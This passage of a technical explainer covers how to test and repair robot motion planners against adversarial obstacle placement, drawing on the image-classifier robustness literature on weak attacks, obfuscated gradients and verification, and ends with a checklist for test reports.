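Dawson and colleagues used this to repair a driving policy that steers partly from camera images. In simulation, its failure rate fell from 4.4% to 0.6% on 1,000 new conditions drawn at random rather than taken from the search. On a real car at one-tenth scale, the policy failed in five of 20 trials before the repair and one of 20 after. If the two versions were equally reliable, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time. The simulation results are much stronger evidence of an improvement, but they can't reveal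 failures that the simulator doesn't model, such as a loose cable.

In one simulated example, the task was to overtake two vehicles on a motorway, and the repaired policy avoided the risky overtaking manoeuvre. This may be sensible driving or a failure to do the task. A planner can avoid collisions by not attempting difficult tasks, so a retest has to count completed tasks as well as failures.

The same program could in principle repair the layout of a work cell. In some of the experiments, its parameters describe robot trajectories or the settings of a power grid rather than a neural network. For the arm and the tool rack, θ could be the positions of the rack and the robot's base, and φ the position of the carton. Dawson and colleagues did not try this, and each evaluation would require many planner runs.

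After any repair, a developer should compare the old and repaired systems on the original failures, in a new search, on unseen scenes and on ordinary tasks. The developer should measure even the old system again on the original failures, because a search tends to select arrangements whose results were low partly by chance. Suppose 49 arrangements all have a true success rate of 80%, and the tester runs the planner 50 times on each. The lowest measured rate will be about 67% on average. If the tester measures that arrangement again without repairing anything, the rate will rise to about 80%, an apparent gain of 13 points.

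The fresh search should have the same budget and running time as the first, or the repaired system may look better only because it faced a weaker attack. The search should also be rerun on the old system with new random seeds, since two searches of the same planner can return different results. If the repair changed the layout or the robot's base, any heatmap used in the search needs rebuilding.

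Testing on unseen scenes shows whether the repair works beyond the arrangements used to develop it. The developer should set these scenes aside before the first search and not adjust the system in response to them, because a scene used to choose between repairs is no longer unseen. Testing the original and repaired planners on the same scenes makes the comparison more precise. Even if the repaired planner handles all 30 scenes in a set, the exact 95% confidence interval for its failure rate on scenes of that kind extends up to 11.6%.

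Testing on ordinary tasks takes many runs because the losses may be small. Telling a success rate of 97% from one of 95% with 80% power takes roughly 1,500 runs of each version. If each run takes half a second, the comparison takes about 25 minutes. On a real arm that needs a minute per attempt, it would take 50 hours. Developers will therefore usually have to measure small losses in simulation and use the physical robot to check for large ones.

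## What does it show when an attack fails, or when one planner outlasts another?

After repairing a planner, a developer runs a new search for failures and hopes to find none. An empty result can mean that the planner is now robust, or that the search didn't cover the regions where it still fails.

Let S* be the planner's worst-case success rate, which is the minimum of s(x), its success rate under perturbation x, over the whole perturbation set B. If a search returns the perturbation x_a, then

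S* ≤ s(x_a).

A planner's success rate under attack is therefore an upper bound on its worst-case success rate, and the bound can be very loose. In the example of two chambers and a gap, a planner still succeeds almost every time against the heatmap search, although the same plug placed in the gap would cut its success rate to zero.

In the third scene of Tang and colleagues' box tests, PRM* still found a plan in 98.8% of runs when a search that queried RRT chose the position of one box. One box placed by the heatmap search lowered that rate to 71.2%. A tester who had tried only the first box might have wrongly concluded that no single box could greatly reduce PRM*'s success rate.

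*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "obscurity" for the difference between the true worst case and the result of one attack. For a planner, it is s(x_a) − S*. Nobody can calculate it without knowing S*, but a stronger attack gives a lower bound. With five boxes in the first scene, the heatmap attack reduced RRT's success to about 53 percentage points below the result of the attack that queries RRT, so the querying attack overstated RRT's worst-case success by at least that much.

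When an attack reduces a planner's success rate to zero, the bound on its worst-case success rate is tight, because the rate can't go any lower. Apart from sampling error, the five-box results show the worst case for those planners and scenes with a five-second limit, but they don't show whether a path remained. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the same asymmetry for image classifiers, where an attacker needs only one attack that works but a defender has to show that none can.

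A tester can tighten the bound by running several attacks and keeping the lowest success rate in each scene. With one box, PRM*'s success rate averages 75.5% over the three scenes under the heatmap attack and 81.9% under the attack that queries PRM*. But the second attack lowered the rate slightly more in the first two scenes, so taking the lower rate in each scene gives an average of 73.9%. The tester should then retest the arrangements that produced those lowest rates, because the lowest of several noisy rates is usually a little too low.

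### Between 4 and 93 boxes for the same planner

Tang and colleagues also compare how many boxes each attack needs to bring a planner's success rate to zero. For PRM* in the third scene, they report:

| How the attack chose the boxes | Boxes needed |
|---|---|
| At random | 93.2 |
| By querying RRT | 10.9 |
| By querying PRM* | 10.0 |
| From the heatmap | 4.4 |

The planner is the same in every row, but the largest count is 21 times the smallest. The count therefore depends on both the planner and the attack. Someone who read only the top row might think PRM* can cope with 90 obstacles.

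Each count is an upper bound on the smallest number of boxes that could stop the planner. The heatmap result shows that five boxes are enough, but fewer might do, because the search tried only a tiny share of the possible arrangements. The random count doesn't tighten this bound, but it suggests that accidental clutter has to fill a noticeable part of the space before it stops PRM*. Ninety-three boxes have a total volume of about 11.6 litres, or 7% of a corridor 60 cm long.

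The larger counts are also less certain, because Tang and colleagues describe no tests with more than five boxes.

### When two planners can be compared

Upper bounds alone can't show that one planner has a better worst case than another. If planner A succeeds in 80% of runs under attack and planner B in 60%, A's worst case could still be 10% and B's 50%. To prove that A is more robust, the tester needs a lower bound for A above the upper bound for B.

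Most tests produce no lower bounds, so in practice testers compare results under attack. The answer can then depend on the attack, as it does for RRT and PRM* in the third scene:

| Test | RRT | PRM* |
|---|---|---|
| Success with five random boxes | 94.4% | 99.0% |
| Success with three heatmap boxes | 65.0% | 47.4% |
| Random boxes needed to reach zero | 91.1 | 93.2 |
| Boxes needed when the attack queries RRT | 11.9 | 10.9 |
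| Heatmap boxes needed to reach zero | 4.9 | 4.4 |

PRM* does better against random boxes, and RRT does better against the other two attacks. The success rates are stronger evidence than the box counts, because both differences in success rate are too large for sampling error to explain easily. The box counts have no published margins of error, and both heatmap counts round up to five.

A comparison of worst cases is fairer if the planners face the same perturbation set, the attacks get equal search effort, and the tester adapts the attack to each planner.

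The perturbation set may have differed between the attacks in the box tests. Tang and colleagues say that their random boxes had to stay in the permitted region, but they don't say whether the same limit applied to the attacks that query a planner. If those attacks could place boxes in a different region, part of the difference in box counts comes from where boxes were allowed.

Equal effort is hard to define when one planner is slower than another. The attack that queried RRT had time for about 2,450 planner runs per task. The attack that queried PRM* had time for only about 800, even though it took more than three times as long. Limiting both attacks to the shorter time would allow about 245 PRM* runs, while 2,450 PRM* runs would take almost three and a half hours. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compares attacks on image classifiers under an equal query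 limit. A planning test should report both the number of runs and the time.

Adapting the attack to each planner matters because boxes chosen to stop one planner may be less effective against another. In the first scene, five boxes chosen by querying RRT left RRT with a success rate of 53.0% and PRM* with 75.2%, a difference of 22 points. When the attack queried PRM* instead, PRM* fell to 71.2%. The difference is therefore 18 points when each planner faces the boxes chosen by querying it.

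Adapting the attack to each planner probably matters more when comparing different types of planner. A tester who used only the obstacle that stopped Vemprala and Kapoor's optimiser would rank RRT far ahead, because RRT could easily go around it. Narrow passages might reverse the ranking, since they are hard for RRT but may be easy for an optimiser whose first guess already goes through them.

Testing two planners on identical boxes still shows which one handles those boxes better, and that may be enough for a developer who expects similar obstacles.

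### How image classifiers lost their apparent robustness

Standard attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient of the classifier's error to find a small change to the pixels that causes a misclassification. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, that appeared to withstand such attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless. Images that fooled the classifiers still existed, but the standard attacks could no longer find them. Athalye and colleagues adapted their attacks to these problems and defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially.

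One of the defences, for example, ran each image through a processing step g before classifying it. The step changed the image only slightly, so g(x) ≈ x, but it had no usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues kept the step when they ran the classifier but ignored it when they calculated the gradient. The resulting gradient was slightly wrong but good enough for the attack to reduce the classifier's accuracy to 0%.

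Uesato and colleagues reached a similar result with attacks that estimate the gradient from many small random changes to the image. A defence called PixelDefend fell from 75% accuracy to less than 10%, and one that removes noise from images fell from 75% to zero. Adversarial training held up much better, with accuracy staying close to 47% under the stronger attack. Some of the apparent robustness was therefore real, but the weaker tests could not distinguish it from the false robustness of the other two defences.

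Randomness in a planner makes the search's scores noisy, which can hide weaknesses much as random gradients do. Athalye and colleagues dealt with random defences by averaging over the randomness, which for a planner means running each arrangement more times. A tester can also fix the planner's random seed while debugging the search. If the search still can't find failures, it probably needs fixing.

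Athalye and colleagues list several signs of a weak attack, and some appear in the box tests:

- An attack with more information should do at least as well as one with less. With five boxes, the attacks that queried a planner left success rates between 37.4% and 75.2%, while the heatmap attack, which queried none, brought every rate to zero.
- A search should beat random sampling. With one box in the first scene, RRT succeeded in 89.2% of runs under the attack that queries it and in 88.0% with a random box.
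- A larger budget should do more damage. In the same scene, PRM* succeeded in 80.2% of runs with one box chosen by querying RRT and in 82.2% with three, although sampling error could explain that rise.

The heatmap attack does better on these checks, but passing them doesn't prove that an attack is strong. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that the checks don't cover every case of obfuscated gradients.

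### What testers of classifiers do now

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) turns these lessons into a checklist. It advises testers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, to adapt attacks to that defence, and to check that doubling the number of search steps does no further damage. It also recommends trying a new attack on a system with a known weakness. In a planning test, that system could be RRT with a time limit of 0.1 seconds. An attack that can't make this planner fail is unlikely to reveal much about a better one.

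*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) shows how much work it takes to adapt an attack to a defence. The researchers read the papers behind thirteen defences, looked for reasons each might still be vulnerable, and built attacks based on those reasons. By 2025, adaptive attacks had broken more than 50 published defences, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025).

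Many testers now use AutoAttack, a set of four attacks from 2020 with fixed settings and automatic convergence checks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity partly to the 2019 checklist. A fixed set makes results easier to compare, but it isn't adapted to later defences. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, concludes that published evidence contradicts the assumption that fixed suites represent safety.

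Implementation errors can weaken an attack too. Cinà and colleagues score each attack by how close it comes, at each budget, to the best result of any attack tested. The APGD attack scored 90.9% with one library's code and 26% with another's. They attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts. A planner test could have the same problem, for example if the attack's model of the arm omits the gripper.

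Some recent work still omits the basic checks. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) examines a defence called Sabre, whose developers hadn't tried an adaptive attack. In the developers' results, the classifier was more accurate after 100 steps of one attack than after a single step of a simpler one, a clear sign that the longer attack wasn't working properly. Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that robustness to small image changes remains largely unsolved and that many evaluations still lack rigour.

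### Which obstacles should count

The relevance of a worst case depends on how realistic the allowed perturbations are. In the tabletop tests, the boxes can float because the stated rules don't require them to be supported. For the trial on a real arm, Tang and colleagues had to mount the boxes rigidly. Bowls and cartons in a kitchen stand on the table, so the worst arrangement of floating boxes may never occur there.

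Let B_table be the subset of arrangements in which every box stands on the table. The minimum over a smaller set can't be lower, so

S*(B) ≤ S*(B_table).

If an arrangement of five floating boxes stops the planner, S*(B) is zero, but S*(B_table) could still be high unless that arrangement is also in B_table. A planner that succeeds against every arrangement of floating boxes also succeeds against every arrangement of boxes on the table, because B_table is a subset of B.

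A planner that fails against floating boxes may still cope with ordinary clutter, because someone who leaves clutter on a table can't hang boxes in the air. Failure against small pixel changes is more informative. Carlini and colleagues accept that limiting attackers to such changes is unrealistic, but say that a classifier that fails against them will almost certainly fail in more realistic conditions. Real attackers can usually do more than make small changes to a few pixels.

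The exclusion zones have the opposite effect and remove some common situations, such as a small jar right beside the cup. A tester could include the jar by replacing the zone around the goal with a check that a path exists.

Requiring boxes to stand on the table also leaves far fewer positions to test. If the corridor is 60 cm long and 60 cm wide, the table has about 900 positions on a 2 cm grid, compared with about 21,000 in the whole corridor. Running RRT 50 times for each table position takes a little over six hours. The tester then has an estimate for every grid position and doesn't need a search to find the worst one. Positions between grid points could still be worse. Three boxes have about 120 million arrangements, which is too many to test this way.

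Developers should decide on and state the set of allowed attacks before testing. Carlini and colleagues say that an attack refutes a claim of robustness only if it respects the limits in that claim. If a developer claims that a planner copes with cartons on a table, a failure caused by a box floating above the table does not refute the claim, although it may still be worth investigating.

### Worst case or average case

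Worst-case tests are most clearly justified when somebody may attack the robot. In their survey of embodied AI, Li and colleagues list collisions, unstable motion and unsafe task execution among the dangers of attacks on planning. An attacker chooses the most damaging obstacle they can place, so it doesn't matter how often that obstacle appears in ordinary use.

Worst-case tests can also find accidents that random tests would miss. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so the system looks the same as one that never fails. Shi and colleagues found that even state-of-the-art walking controllers could fail under small, well-designed sequences of disturbances. Worst-case tests are also useful because few developers have a model of how often each obstacle occurs, and these tests don't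 need one.

The main argument for average-case tests is that some failure is nearly always possible. Lee and colleagues note that an oncoming car can swerve into another lane at the last moment and cause a crash that no driver could avoid. If the perturbation set allows this, every driving system has a worst case of zero, and the test can't distinguish between them. The five-box heatmap tests have the same problem, but tests with random boxes still distinguish between the three planners.

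An average is also much easier to estimate than a minimum. A few hundred random draws from the chosen distribution give a success rate with a known margin of error, while a search for the minimum gives only an upper bound that may be far from the true minimum. However, the average applies only to that distribution.

With three boxes in the third scene, PRM* does 4.4 points better than RRT under random placement and 17.6 points worse under heatmap placement. If a share f of scenes has boxes placed as the heatmap search would place them and the rest have random ones, PRM* succeeds more often overall when

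4.4(1 − f) > 17.6f,

which means that f must be below 20%. For accidental clutter, f is probably far below that, so PRM* is the better choice on success rate alone. A saboteur would bring f close to 1. The calculation treats every failure as equally costly, but a collision usually costs far more than a timeout, and a developer who expects collisions should give the worst case more weight.

### What verification adds

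Verification can supply the missing lower bound. If a proof shows that the planner succeeds in at least a share L of runs for every perturbation in the set, then

L ≤ S* ≤ s(x_a).

If the proven lower bound L is 90% and the strongest attack leaves 93%, the worst case is between 90% and 93%. Without the proof, it could be anywhere from 0 to 93%.

According to Lee and colleagues, formal verification can prove that a model contains no failures, but it scales poorly because it has to cover every case. Engineers often simplify the model or verify only part of the system, and the proof then applies only to that simplified model or part. If the verification program finds no proof, engineers usually still don't know whether the model contains failures.

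When A* plans on a grid and a single obstacle fills one cell without affecting any others, the search by Szvoren and colleagues along the original path already gives the exact longest detour, measured from the start.

It is much harder to prove that RRT will reliably find a path under attack than to prove that some path survives every permitted attack. RRT is probabilistically complete, meaning that if a path exists, its chance of finding one approaches 100% as running time increases without limit. That doesn't guarantee any minimum success rate after five seconds.

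Suppose the tester records 20 paths from the start to the goal region and finds that no permitted box touches more than six of them. Three boxes can then block at most 18 paths, so at least two stay open wherever the attacker puts the boxes. In general, if there are K paths and no box touches more than k, at least one survives M boxes whenever

M · k < K.

Checking 21,000 positions against 20 paths means 420,000 comparisons, which take little computation once the tester has recorded the cells the arm sweeps through. The tester can cover positions between the points of a 2 cm grid by using 7 cm boxes instead of 5 cm ones. A planner that tried its 20 stored paths before starting RRT would succeed against every arrangement of three boxes, provided its collision checks finished in time.

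This proof may not work for a real arm, because the arm's paths often share space near the shoulder or the cup. If a single permitted box touches all 20 paths, the proof guarantees nothing, though that box's position is a good one to try in the next attack. Tang and colleagues publish no lower bound.

Learned policies are even harder to verify. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues wrote that proofs usually worked only for neural networks designed with such proofs in mind, and that even modestly sized networks were often too large. The proofs also covered only specific inputs. A proof about one of a robot's camera images would not cover the next, and a single task can involve hundreds.

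### What a test report should contain

Regulation doesn't yet settle the format. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires robustness from high-risk AI systems but doesn't specify how to evaluate it, as *Auto-ART* points out. Carlini and colleagues warn against following any checklist mechanically, since a weak defence can satisfy every item. With that caution, readers need the following to interpret a planner's results:

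- The perturbation set: the shape and size of the obstacles, where they may go, what must support them, and any exclusion zones. The report should also explain whether the set represents an attacker, ordinary clutter or neither.
- The planner: its version, settings, time limit and number of attempts, and the computer it ran on.
- The failure criterion, with timeouts, collisions and delays counted separately.
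- The success rate with nothing added, and the rate with random perturbations at every budget.
- The search: what it knew about the planner, how the tester adapted it, how many planner runs and seconds it used, and whether doubling the effort found anything worse.
- The results for every scene, budget and attack, including attacks that failed. For each scene, the report should identify the lowest success rate and give a fresh measurement of it.
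- The number of runs and scenes, with intervals that account for both.
- Evidence that a path existed in the failed scenes, or a proof that none did.
- Any lower bound, with the assumptions behind the proof.
- The code, random seeds, scene files and obstacle coordinates, so that someone else can try a stronger attack.
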